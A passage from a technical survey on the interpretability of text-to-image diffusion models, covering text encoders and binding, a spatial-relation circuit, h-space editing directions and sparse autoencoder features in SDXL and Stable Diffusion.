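On a standard benchmark that scores images automatically from 0 to 1, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.11 for two-dimensional spatial relations. Attend-and-Excite scored 0.10, SynGen 0.12 and CCG Diffusion 0.31. On Sana, a recent diffusion transformer, CCG Diffusion raised the score from 0.31 to 0.45.

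CCG Diffusion also rewrites the prompt, so the two explanations can be compared. For "a blue banana and a green vase", it adds a prefix that places the banana on the left and the vase on the right, and a separate loss pulls their maps to those sides. On Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP, removing the map loss lowered the color score by 0.030 and removing the prefix lowered it by 0.021. On Sana, whose text encoder is the language model Gemma 2, removing the map loss made no significant difference, but removing the prefix lowered the score by 0.065.

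Yamaki and colleagues found a similar contrast with ambiguous sentences such as "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope". When the girl is meant to have the telescope, their method rewrites the prompt as "It is the girl with a telescope that the boy looks at." Without this rewriting, the share of images with the intended meaning fell by 18 percentage points on Sana and by a statistically insignificant 4 points on Stable Diffusion. They suggest that Stable Diffusion benefits less from a clearer prompt because CLIP represents such differences in wording poorly. However, the two models differ in much besides their text encoders.

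### Inside the text encoder

In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) generated images from the text encoder's intermediate states. They took the vectors for the whole prompt after a middle layer, applied the encoder's final normalization and passed the result to the unmodified denoising network. They tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a version of CLIP, and DeepFloyd, which uses T5.

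In DeepFloyd's T5 text encoder, single objects became recognizable between layers 4 and 16, objects with a color at layers 16 to 20, and pairs of colored objects only at layers 20 to 24. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 gave clouds as frosting, and only the last layer gave the right scene. Toker and colleagues describe the early states as a "bag of concepts". In CLIP, the noun mentioned first usually appeared at an earlier layer, whatever its grammatical role, while in T5 the noun higher in the sentence's grammatical structure tended to appear first.

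When the final picture is right, the encoder's later layers seem to have done much of the binding. But the denoising network was never trained on vectors from the middle layers, so those vectors may already contain some of the missing relations in a form the network cannot use.

*TIE* (Hong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that when a prompt described two colored objects, the second color was missing or wrong more often than the first. CLIP reads from left to right, so each token's vector can include information only from that token and earlier ones. Later words also had vectors closer to the average direction of CLIP's vectors. To test whether this closeness matters, Hong and colleagues rotated the vectors of objects and attributes without changing their length. Rotating them toward the average direction raised the share of missing concepts from 27.3% to 35.7%, and rotating them away lowered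 it to 22.3%. Random rotations of the same size had almost no effect.

Another experiment blocked tokens from attending to an attribute word in a single layer of the text encoder. Blocking it in the first layer raised the rate at which the attribute went missing by 58.5 percentage points, compared with 1.0 in a middle layer. Blocking function words in the first layer changed the encoder's output 8.4 times as much but raised the rate by only 1.5 points. The failures therefore depended on which information was lost rather than on how much the output changed. This is strong evidence that errors can begin in the encoder, but it doesn't show what share of ordinary failures begin there.

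Hong and colleagues then compared remedies on SDXL. A single change to the text embeddings raised the color score from 0.594 to 0.700, while Attend-and-Excite and SynGen left it at about 0.59. This may not count against the attention explanation, because neither method was designed for SDXL and the way the team adapted them may explain the result. When Yamaki and colleagues adapted SynGen to Sana, it raised the color score from 0.68 to 0.80.

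The encoder also outputs vectors for padding tokens. These receive some of the attention in SDXL, but they may not carry information. *Padding Tone* (2025) tested this by replacing either the word vectors or the padding vectors with padding from an empty prompt. In Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, replacing the padding made almost no difference. In two models whose text encoders had been trained further for image generation, the padding alone could produce images that fit the prompt.

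In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, the padding carries little information when it leaves the encoder, but joint attention can write information into it during denoising. *Padding Tone* tested this in FLUX by repeating the replacement before every attention block at every step. Images made from the padding alone had a CLIP similarity of 0.22 to the prompt, compared with 0.10 for clean padding and 0.33 for the full input. For a prompt describing a cozy living room with a napping raccoon, the padding gave a cozy style but not the scene. The paper compares these tokens to registers, where a network stores intermediate results. A method that adjusts only the attention maps of the prompt's words misses any information that reaches the image through the padding.

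### A circuit for "above"

It is hard to separate the encoder's role from the denoising network's in a generator that is already trained. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small models from scratch so that they could choose the encoder. Each of their 10,000 training images shows two different shapes, one red and one blue, on a gray background of 128 × 128 pixels. The captions follow a pattern such as "red square is above blue circle", with varied wording for eight directions. Some captions omit the colors, and captions for overlapping shapes describe one as in front of or behind the other.

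The denoising network copies the design of PixArt, with cross-attention to fixed text embeddings. Its largest version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. One set of models used T5 embeddings. Another used a fixed random vector for each token, plus a code for the token's position in the sentence. The random vectors contain no information about the other words in the sentence, so in these models all the binding had to happen in the denoising network.

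Without the position codes, 90% of images had the right colors, but only 42% had the right binding and 21% the right spatial relation. With the codes, binding was right in 86% of images and the relation in 84%. Both the T5 and the random-vector models learned color first, then shape, then which color belonged to which shape, and finally the spatial relation. The stages were closer together with T5.

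Wang and colleagues looked for the responsible heads by grouping tokens into categories, such as "first object" and "relation word", and averaging the attention between categories over all steps. In the largest random-vector model, head 8 in layer 2 (L2H8) stood out for passing information from relation words to the first object. It was active from the first step, when the latent is pure noise, so it must have relied on something other than the picture.

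It relied on the image positions. Let $e(p)$ be the code for position $p$, and $v_{\text{above}}$ the vector for "above" after a small learned network has processed it. Leaving out the constant scaling, the attention score is

$$s(p) = \left(W_Q\, e(p)\right)^{\top}\left(W_K\, v_{\text{above}}\right) = e(p)^{\top} u, \qquad u = W_Q^{\top} W_K\, v_{\text{above}}$$

The position code consists of sine and cosine waves of different frequencies along the height and width of the image. Since $u$ is the same at every position, the score is a fixed weighted sum of these waves. Suppose $u$ picks out only the slow vertical wave $\cos(\pi y)$, where $y$ runs from 0 at the top to 1 at the bottom. The score then falls smoothly from 1 along the top edge to 0 across the middle and −1 along the bottom. The actual head combines more waves, but when Wang and colleagues multiplied out its weights for "above",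 they also got a smooth gradient, highest at the top. The pattern for "below and right" was close to the sum of the patterns for "below" and "right", as expected if the score is linear in the word's vector.

Because of the gradient, positions near the top take in more of the value vector for "above". Head L2H8 uses this to write a tag into the residual stream that marks where the first object should go. Head 3 in layer 4 (L4H3) reads the tag and makes tagged positions attend to the word for the first object's shape, mostly at steps 4 to 8 of 14. It then writes the shape's features there. In a test of this link, L4H3 received only position codes and the output of L2H8, and the tagged positions attended to "square". Without the output of L2H8, there was no clear pattern.

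Blocking L2H8 from reading the relation words cut relation accuracy from 67% to 33%. (The 67% baseline is lower than the 84% in the main evaluation.) Blocking L4H3 from reading the object words cut shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. Blocking other heads in the same way had little effect. L2H8 is important for placing objects, but 33% is still well above the 12.5% expected by chance. Most shapes were also still correct when L4H3 was blocked, so these two heads cannot be the only route for this information.

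The circuit was different with T5. Blocking attention to the relation word hardly mattered, but blocking attention to the second shape word lowered shape, binding and relation accuracy by about 50%. T5 had already mixed the relation into the vector for that word. Wang and colleagues split this vector into parts for the two shapes, the second object's color and the relation. In a prompt with a circle to the lower left of a square, they replaced the relation part of the vector at "square" with one for another direction, scaled up threefold. The objects moved to match the new direction and kept their shapes and colors.

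This arrangement proved fragile. The table gives relation accuracy for the largest models before and after the team inserted "the" before the second object.

| Text embeddings | Without "the" | With "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors with position codes | 84% | 86% |
| T5 | 81% | 50% |
| CLIP | 76% | 78% |

In the T5 model, the filler word shifted the vector at the second shape word along the directions that encode spatial relations. On average, the first object was 34 pixels to the left of the second, even though the prompts covered all spatial directions equally. Colors and shapes stayed correct. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to packing so much information into one token, but that can't be the whole reason, because a smaller version of the CLIP model also depended mainly on the second shape word and the filler word didn't hurt its performance either.

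### From the toy to large generators

The training captions included "the" only inside relation phrases such as "to the left of", never before a shape or its color, so the T5 model could not learn that an article there makes no difference. A large generator trained on varied captions would probably have learned this. The fragility therefore shows a weakness in one possible mechanism, but does not imply that commercial systems will fail whenever a prompt contains an article.

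Wang and colleagues also examined PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained generator with the same basic design and a T5 encoder. It handled relations so poorly that only 8 of 30 object pairs gave usable results. They blocked words one at a time in the prompt it handled best, "A dog is on the left of a human". Most of the spatial information was in the relation words, with some in the nouns, whereas their own T5 model had hardly used the relation words. Three heads had weights that turned relations into gradients, but the team reported no ablation of them. The gradient mechanism may exist in a large model, although the words it relies on seem to depend on training.

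They conclude that improving text encoders may matter more than changing the denoising network. The results on Sana suggest that a better encoder is not enough for spatial relations. CCG Diffusion's score fell from 0.45 to 0.33 when the loss on object positions was removed, even though its encoder is a language model. The circuit also depends on fixed text embeddings and explicit position codes. The text vectors in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 change from block to block, and Wang and colleagues left SDXL for future work partly because its U-Net has no explicit position codes.

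## Editing directions in the bottleneck of a U-Net

A diffusion model trained only on photographs of faces takes no prompt, yet some of the faces it generates are smiling and others are not. Some difference in its activations must cause this, so adding the right vector to them should make any face smile. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, found such vectors in the bottleneck of the U-Net and named the space of activations there h-space.

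*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) uses a face model whose images have 256 × 256 pixels in three colors, or 196,608 numbers. The model's bottleneck holds a sixth as many, with 512 numbers at each of 8 × 8 positions, or 32,768. The network computes new bottleneck activations $h_t$ at every step, and an edit adds a vector $\Delta h_t$ to them.

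Kwon and colleagues call h-space semantic because its vectors can be used to control attributes of an image. A vector optimized to make one person smile also made other people smile, and averaging the vectors from 20 images gave almost the same result. Scaling the vector changed the strength of the smile, and negative multiples reversed the effect, although the training had used only positive ones. Adding the vectors for "young" and "sad" changed both attributes. A single vector averaged over the edited steps worked nearly as well as a separate one for each step, at least for attributes found in the training images.

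A vector optimized for the network's output, the predicted noise, did not transfer to other images and distorted them. The evidence for these properties is mostly example pictures. Most published edits use a small network that computes $\Delta h_t$ from the image's own activations, so they don't test whether one fixed vector works for every image.

### Why a shift in the noise nearly cancels

The deterministic sampler's update can be written as $x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t + D_t$, where $P_t$ is the clean prediction and $D_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon$ points back toward the noise. Both terms depend on the predicted noise $\epsilon$, but raising $\epsilon$ lowers $P_t$ and raises $D_t$. If an edit changes the predicted noise by $\Delta\epsilon$, the next latent changes by

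$$\Delta x_{t-1} = \left(\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}} - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\right)\Delta\epsilon$$

When $\bar\alpha$ rises from 0.50 to 0.52 in one step, the two terms in the brackets are 0.693 and 0.721. A unit change in the predicted noise then moves the next latent by only about 0.03. If the change reaches $P_t$ but not $D_t$, it moves the latent by 0.72, about 25 times as far. Kwon and colleagues therefore compute $P_t$ with the edited bottleneck and $D_t$ with the original one. They call this the asymmetric reverse process (Asyrp). It requires running the network twice per step.

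Haas and colleagues edited images without Asyrp's asymmetry. They added the vector once and used the resulting noise prediction in both terms. After they adjusted the vector's scale, the edits looked very similar to Asyrp's, so the asymmetry amplifies an edit but isn't necessary for it.

This makes sense because small changes can add up over many steps. With $\sigma_t = \sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$, the update becomes

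$$\frac{x_{t-1}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}} = \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} + (\sigma_{t-1}-\sigma_t)\,\epsilon$$

At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.50$, $\sigma_t$ is 1, and it falls to 0 by the end of sampling. Raising every noise prediction from that point on by one unit would lower the final value by one unit if the predictions otherwise stayed the same. In practice, they also change in response to the altered latent. Still, an edit repeated over many steps may persist despite the cancellation within each step.

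### Ways to find a direction

Kwon and colleagues used CLIP to supervise the search. For a smile, they take the difference $\Delta T$ between CLIP's vectors for "smiling face" and "face", and the difference $\Delta I$ between its vectors for the edited and original clean predictions. The loss is

$$1-\frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{\|\Delta I\|\,\|\Delta T\|}$$

plus a penalty for changing the prediction too much. Training takes about 20 minutes on three graphics cards and leaves the diffusion model unchanged. The method edits only the early steps, until the clean prediction already resembles the finished image. To edit a real photograph, it first runs the deterministic sampler backward to find the photograph's starting noise.

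In a study with 80 participants, Kwon and colleagues compared their bottleneck edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole diffusion model for each attribute. Participants preferred the bottleneck edits 95% of the time for face attributes like those in the training images, 63% of the time for unfamiliar face attributes such as "Neanderthal", and 77% of the time for churches.

Haas and colleagues showed that editing directions can also be found by simple averaging. They generated faces, scored them with an attribute classifier, and subtracted the average bottleneck activations of low-scoring images from those of high-scoring ones. They needed only a few labeled examples to find a smile direction this way, but more than 200 when they applied the same method to the starting noise. This supports the idea that the bottleneck represents smiles more simply than the noise does.

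Principal component analysis can also find editing directions without labels, by finding those along which activations vary most across many samples. Some of these directions changed pose, gender, age or smile. Random vectors of the same length made only small changes, and longer random vectors degraded the image. Principal component analysis missed local changes such as closing the eyes.

Haas and colleagues found editing directions using the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output number changes with each bottleneck number. Its leading singular vectors are the directions that most change the predicted noise, and therefore the predicted clean image, per unit of length. For the face model they studied, the matrix would have more than six billion entries, so they computed the vectors by repeated multiplication without storing it. The directions opened and closed the eyes, raised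 the eyebrows and moved the mouth. Each came from a single image but had similar effects on other faces.

People still have to decide what such directions mean, and a direction can have a large, consistent effect without being meaningful. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, trained a set of directions together with a second network that predicted the direction and strength of each edit from the images before and after it. On handwritten digits, this initially produced directions that turned every digit into the same meaningless pattern, and penalizing changes to the pixels didn't prevent this. They got useful directions only after adding a discriminator, a network trained to tell edited images from unedited ones, and rewarding edits that it classified as unedited.

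### The pullback metric

Haas and colleagues' Jacobian describes how the bottleneck affects the output. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, studied the link from the noisy image to the bottleneck. Adding an arbitrary vector to a noisy image usually spoils the picture, so they measured the size of a small change $v$ by how far it moves the bottleneck:

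$$\|v\|_{\text{pb}}^2 = v^{\top}J^{\top}J\,v, \qquad J = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

This is called a pullback metric because it measures a change to the noisy image by the distance that change produces in h-space. Suppose the image and the bottleneck each had two numbers, and $J$ multiplied the first by 3 and the second by 0.1. A unit change to the first number would have a pullback length of 3, and a unit change to the second would have a length of 0.1. The best directions for editing are the unit vectors with the greatest pullback length, which are the leading singular vectors of $J$.

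*Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that measuring distance in the finished image instead would require differentiating through every sampling step, perhaps 100 of them, which takes a lot of computation for large models.

Park and colleagues edit the latent at a single step. They add a multiple of $\epsilon_\theta(x_t+v)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$. This gave cleaner images than adding $v$ itself, though they could not explain why. Edits at the first step changed age or species, while edits at 60% of the maximum timestep changed details such as nose color and facial expression. Random vectors severely distorted the images.

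The edit changes the noisy image and uses the bottleneck only for measurement, so these vectors are not bottleneck directions in the strict sense. The edit also changes what passes through the skip connections, so a successful edit doesn't show that the bottleneck alone produced the new attribute.

Park and colleagues' results qualify the claim that directions work across images and steps. They compared the spaces spanned by the top 50 directions for different images and found that these were most alike at the first step and became less alike as the pictures took shape. Directions transferred well between images at the first step but poorly at 60% of the maximum timestep. The spaces also changed more from step to step in a model trained on ImageNet than in one trained on faces, so the consistency that Kwon and colleagues found may be partly due to the narrow datasets they used. An earlier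 version of the method, *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023), averaged directions from single images into general ones, but Zhang and colleagues object that this fails for many attributes.

*Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026) also treats the model's semantic space as changing over the denoising steps. To make one sharp picture of a concept, its method adjusts several starting noises until their denoising paths converge, instead of averaging activations at a fixed step.

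The pullback metric relies on a further assumption, that ordinary straight-line distance makes sense in h-space. Park, Shaheryar and colleagues (2025), in *FLUID*, report that bottleneck activations lie in a thin shell, close to the surface of a sphere. Adding a perpendicular vector half as long as the activation would make it 12% longer and move it off the shell. They suggest that straight-line edits appear to work because later normalization layers bring the activations back, though some artifacts remain. Their alternative rotates the activation toward the edit direction:

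$$\hat h = \|h\|\left(\cos\theta\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}+\sin\theta\,u\right)$$

Here $u$ is the part of the unit-length edit direction perpendicular to $h$, and $\theta$ sets the strength of the edit. They used both kinds of edit to replace the identity of a face while keeping attributes such as age and gender.

### Entangled attributes

A direction that adds glasses may also make a person look older, since the two often go together in the training images. Haas and colleagues tried to separate such attributes by projection. To remove direction $v_2$ from direction $v_1$, they compute

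$$v_{1\perp2}=v_1-\frac{\langle v_1,v_2\rangle}{\|v_2\|^2}\,v_2$$

The experiment tested five attributes by editing 100 random faces and using CLIP to measure how much each attribute changed. It was repeated ten times. The table shows the change in the intended attribute and the largest change in any of the other four.

| Edit | Intended, before projection | Largest other, before | Intended, after projection | Largest other, after |
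|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | gender, 0.31 | 0.24 | glasses, 0.20 |
| Glasses | 0.32 | age, 0.68 | 0.38 | hat, 0.36 |
| Age | 0.74 | gender, 0.66 | 0.59 | glasses, 0.38 |
| Gender | 0.66 | age, 0.58 | 0.39 | smile, 0.20 |
| Hat | 0.41 | gender, 0.66 | 0.44 | smile, 0.13 |

Before projection, three of the five directions changed another attribute more than their own. Afterward, each direction changed its own attribute most, but the glasses direction still affected hats almost as much as glasses, and its effect on hats had grown from 0.14 to 0.36. Projection removes the overlap between two vectors, but the rest of the network can still turn perpendicular vectors into related changes. The measurements may also include CLIP's associations between attributes.

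Directions found without labels can also change more than one attribute. In Park and colleagues' experiments, a direction that added a beard also turned a woman into a man. They attribute this to the training data, in which women rarely have beards.

### What bypasses the bottleneck

The bottleneck determines only part of the image. In *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024) took the bottleneck activations from one photograph and used them while regenerating another. The result showed the person from the first photograph with elements of the second, such as its colors and background. Haas and colleagues found that a similar swap changed high-level features such as gender but not the background. The remaining information must come through other routes, such as the skip connections and the latent.

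The swapped pictures were also badly distorted, and Jeong and colleagues found that mismatched activation sizes were a likely reason. Within one image, the overall size of the bottleneck activations correlated with the size of the matching skip connection's activations, at roughly 0.3 or more and most strongly in the early steps. For skip connections from other images, the correlation was near zero. Blending the two bottlenecks while keeping the original size reduced the artifacts. The results of a plain swap therefore reflect both the information in the bottleneck and a combination of activations that the network wouldn't normally produce.

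Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their edits seldom change the overall style or peripheral objects. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), which uses h-space to guide a latent diffusion model toward an artist's style, found that bottleneck activations for different artists formed separate clusters at all four noise levels it examined. Information about style evidently reaches the bottleneck, but this correlation doesn't show that the bottleneck activations determine the image's style. The network could still apply much of the style through the skip connections.

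### Beyond aligned faces

The clearest directions come from models trained on a single kind of image, especially faces.

| Work | Training images | What the directions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | faces, painted portraits, dogs, churches, bedrooms | expression, age, hair, building material |
| Haas and colleagues | faces, churches, bedrooms | pose, age, gender, glasses, eyes and mouth; less interpretable for buildings and rooms |
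| Park and colleagues | faces, animals, flowers, ImageNet, Stable Diffusion's training images | age, gender, species, texture |
| *FLUID* | faces | identity |

Face datasets usually align photos so that eyes and mouths appear in about the same places. This probably helps, because a fixed vector covers all 8 × 8 positions of the bottleneck and can target the mouth only if the mouth is always in the same place. Bedrooms have no common layout. Newer methods still use face images for comparison. *CASL* (2026), which looks for sparse features instead of single directions, uses Asyrp as a baseline on a model trained on the face dataset CelebA-HQ. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) tries to transfer already disentangled controls into h-space by following its local geometry.

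Kwon and colleagues left testing on Stable Diffusion to future work, warning that its different structure could change what the bottleneck represents. Park and colleagues applied their own method to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and found that the prompt changes the directions. With the prompt "lion", all the leading directions made an animal more like a lion. Across 50 image captions, similar prompts gave similar sets of directions, but the prompt's influence weakened in later denoising steps.

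Some edits to Stable Diffusion failed. Face models allow broad changes at the first step, but editing Stable Diffusion there often changed the image suddenly and drastically, except in landscapes. Prompts for a pose or action could change the subject's identity. Turning a giraffe into a tiger worked poorly because their shapes differ too much, and some edits also altered the background. Even a good bottleneck vector competes with the text that enters through cross-attention elsewhere in the U-Net.

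Park and colleagues leave open whether any features of diffusion transformers have the simple geometry that the pullback metric requires. Distances can also be defined without a bottleneck. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes one metric based on the full path from noise to image for deterministic samplers, and another based on probability distributions for random ones. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) derives a metric for noisy images without further training. None of these metrics identifies a layer that controls an attribute, and researchers looking for low-dimensional controls in transformers have turned to unusually large activations instead.

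## Sparse features in U-Net generators

Researchers find a bottleneck direction by searching for one attribute, such as a smile, or by interpreting a few leading directions. Neither method lists everything a layer represents. The simplest list would be the layer's neurons, the individual values in its activations, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

The usual explanation for these mixed neurons is superposition. A layer with $d$ numbers at each position can have only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but far more nearly perpendicular ones. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) cites a lower bound of $\exp(d\epsilon^2/8)$ unit vectors whose pairwise dot products are all at most $\epsilon$. With $d = 1{,}280$, as in the deeper layers of Stable Diffusion, and $\epsilon = 0.3$, the bound is about 1.8 million. If the network assigns concepts to such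 directions, every neuron contributes to many concepts. Concepts interfere when too many are active together, so the scheme works only if few apply at any one position.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder relies on this assumption. Its encoder turns the activation $h$ at one position into a long list of coefficients $s$, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

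$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)+c)\big), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_\rho s_\rho\, f_\rho$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero, and ReLU removes any negative values that remain. The vectors $f_\rho$ are the columns of the decoder's weight matrix, one per feature, and $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets. Training minimizes the reconstruction loss $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ over millions of activations, without labels. A small extra term trains features that have long been inactive and would otherwise stay unused.

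Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three features, with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For the activation (3, 4), an encoder that takes dot products gets scores of 3, 4 and 5. With $k=1$, only the third feature stays active, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives back (3, 4) exactly. The first neuron would also have the value 3 if only the first feature were active, at strength 3, so its value doesn't distinguish the two cases, while the sparse code does.

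### Painting with features in SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues avoided the problem of many denoising steps by using SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL trained to produce an image in one to four steps. They ablated its 11 transformer blocks one at a time and picked the four whose removal visibly changed the image most. They trained an autoencoder on each chosen block's update, which is its output minus its input. Generating images in one step from 1.5 million captions gave 16 × 16 vectors per image, or 384 million per block. Each autoencoder has 5,120 features, four times the length of the vectors.

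The same encoder runs at all 256 positions, so every feature has a 16 × 16 map of where it is active. Unlike the attention map of a word, this map comes with a vector that can be written back into the network. To paint a feature into a region, Surkov and colleagues add its vector to the block's update there:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + \alpha M_{ij}\, f_\rho$$

Here $M$ is a hand-drawn mask of zeros and ones, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They add the vector to the original update instead of editing the coefficients and decoding them, because the decoder loses information. With $k=10$, the dictionaries explained only 59% to 74% of the variance in the updates.

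SDXL itself uses guidance, which complicates painting. Adding a tiger-texture feature to both the prompted and unprompted runs had no visible effect, even at double strength. Adding the feature in the prompted run and subtracting it in the unprompted run worked best. If the two outputs shift by $\delta$ and $-\delta$, the guided prediction shifts by $(2s-1)\delta$, which is $14\delta$ at a guidance scale of $s = 7.5$. Guidance doesn't amplify a shift that is the same in both runs.

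To check whether features have consistent meanings, Surkov and colleagues compared images that strongly activate the same feature. In the block they call down.2.1, the average CLIP similarity between such images was 0.76, compared with 0.65 for neurons and 0.57 for random images. They also had GPT-4o write a caption for each feature in this block, such as "Yarn and Knitting Textiles". When they generated images from prompts close to a feature's caption, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of the images, compared with 6% for random prompts. So a feature can be inactive even when the prompt describes its supposed subject, although some captions may be wrong and the model doesn't always follow the prompt.

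### Composition, detail and style

The four blocks had different effects.

| Block | Place in the U-Net | Effect of its features |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | down path | composition: which objects and settings appear, and how they are framed |
| mid.0 | bottleneck | subtle and hard to describe |
| up.0.0 | up path | local details, such as ears or buttons, where the context suits them |
| up.0.1 | up path | color, texture, lighting and style |

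Users of SDXL already knew down.2.1 as the "composition" block and up.0.1 as the "style" block. The behavior of thousands of individual features now supports these names. Strongly suppressing a feature in up.0.1 changed pixel colors by an average of 125 inside the feature's active area and 27 outside it, on a scale up to 765. For down.2.1, the averages were 148 inside and 116 outside. (The paper's table reverses the labels for the two areas, contradicting its text.) Composition features therefore change the whole picture even when they are active in only part of it.

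The weak effect of mid.0 is surprising because the bottleneck was the best place to edit in earlier work on face models. SDXL has far more computation around its bottleneck, including ten transformer layers in each of these blocks, so other blocks may do much of what the bottleneck does in a small face model.

### RIEBench

Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark, RIEBench, to test whether features can transfer one visual property between images. It has 296 pairs of prompts in nine categories of edit, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with a pig. The model generates both images from the same noise, and a segmentation model outlines the bunny and the pig. Each feature's average coefficient inside the outline, $s_\rho$, then gives a score:

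$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s_\rho^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{pig}}} - \frac{s_\rho^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{bunny}}}$$

Surkov and colleagues generated the bunny again while adding the highest-scoring features and subtracting the lowest-scoring ones. A good edit raises the CLIP similarity to the pig prompt while keeping the LPIPS distance from the original bunny small. They compared features with each block's 51,200 neurons and with activation steering, which transfers the whole update inside the outline.

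For a given LPIPS distance, features gave higher CLIP similarity than neurons or steering in eight of the nine categories. The exception was deleting an object, which often reappeared elsewhere in the picture. Steering was still highly effective, and transferring more and more features at normal strength came close to matching it. The dictionary's main benefit is therefore finer control, since it allows a partial transfer that whole activations don't.

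The block that supplied most of the selected features also varied with the type of edit. Most came from up.0.1 for changes of color, material, background or style, and from up.0.0 for adding, deleting or changing an object, its content or its pose. Few came from down.2.1, although its features had large effects when painted by hand. The two images in a pair share their noise and most of their prompt, so their compositions probably differ little. These counts show which features differ between the images, not how much each one contributes to the edit.

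The dictionaries also worked, without retraining, on four-step SDXL Turbo and on ordinary SDXL with 20 or more steps. They still explained much of the variance, and the active features soon changed little from one step to the next. FLUX needed a new dictionary because its activations are different. Surkov and colleagues trained one with 12,288 features on layer 18 of FLUX.1 "schnell" in one-step generation, and its features could also change images that the "dev" version generated in 25 steps. Their evidence for FLUX is a set of example images.

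### What can be read and changed at each step

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate dictionaries for the first, middle and last of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They labeled the features using an object detector and a segmentation model rather than a language model. These two models outlined the objects in 40,000 generated images, and a feature was labeled "dog", for example, if its map overlapped the dog outlines with an IoU above 0.5.

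These labels let them predict where each noun in a prompt would appear. Regions predicted from bottleneck features at the first step matched the finished objects with an average IoU of about 0.26. The clean prediction shows nothing recognizable at that step, so the activations contain a rough layout before any picture is visible. Accuracy rose until about the middle step and then leveled off. They could read the layout from all three blocks they studied, which were the bottleneck and a block on each side of it. This is compatible with the different roles that Surkov and colleagues found, because a block can contain information about the layout without being the best place to change it.

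Tinaz and colleagues then edited the bottleneck at different stages. In one test, they tried to confine an object to a chosen quarter of the image by adding its features there and subtracting them elsewhere. In the other, they added a feature for cartoons, beaches or paintings across the whole image for 1,000 prompts, and counted an edit as a success if CLIP similarity to the concept rose at all.

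| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter (chance 25%) | Style edit succeeded | Average rise in CLIP similarity | LPIPS distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

Edits early in generation could move objects, but attempts to change the style at that stage rearranged the scene instead. Middle edits changed the style without changing the layout, and late edits changed only fine texture. Although the layout is easy to read from the features by the middle of generation, it is hard to change by editing them at that point.

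The comparison between stages is somewhat uneven. The strength setting for moving objects was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the late stage, and the late stage covered half as much of the process as either of the others. Stronger edits in the middle stage might have moved more objects, though the edits there already distorted the pictures. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the early edits needed so much strength because information bypassed them through the skip connections and the unprompted run.

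Some features were active only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed. TopK makes the autoencoder use a fixed number of features even where fewer are meaningful, so the location-specific ones may only serve to reduce the reconstruction error.

### Breeds, shapes and textures in different layers

In *Revelio* (2025), Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 real photographs and an empty prompt to remove the influence of text. They averaged each layer's activations over all positions and trained dictionaries on the results, so their features describe whole images and have no spatial maps. On photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, bottleneck features grouped animals by pose or position, such as side views of dogs. Features from a layer in the middle of the up path picked out breeds such as Persian cats, and those from a later layer responded to textures such as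 grass.

The same layer can seem to hold "classes" or "styles" depending on the images used to examine it. In a collection of very different objects, bottleneck features picked out classes such as elephants and sailing ships, while the up-path layer that had separated dog breeds gave features for sketches and white backgrounds. Shape alone is enough to distinguish an elephant from a ship, but not to tell dog breeds apart.

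Kim and colleagues measured purity by the standard deviation of the class labels among the ten images that most activated a feature. The bottleneck scored 9.48 on the pets. If the labels are the numbers 1 to 37, a random mixture would score about 10.7, so those features carry almost no information about breed. The measure also depends on how the classes happen to be numbered. Small classifiers trained on the layers' activations provide more direct support, since they identified breeds best from the same up-path layer. Kim and colleagues report that the level of detail also varies with the model's architecture and training data.

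### Removing a concept by blocking features

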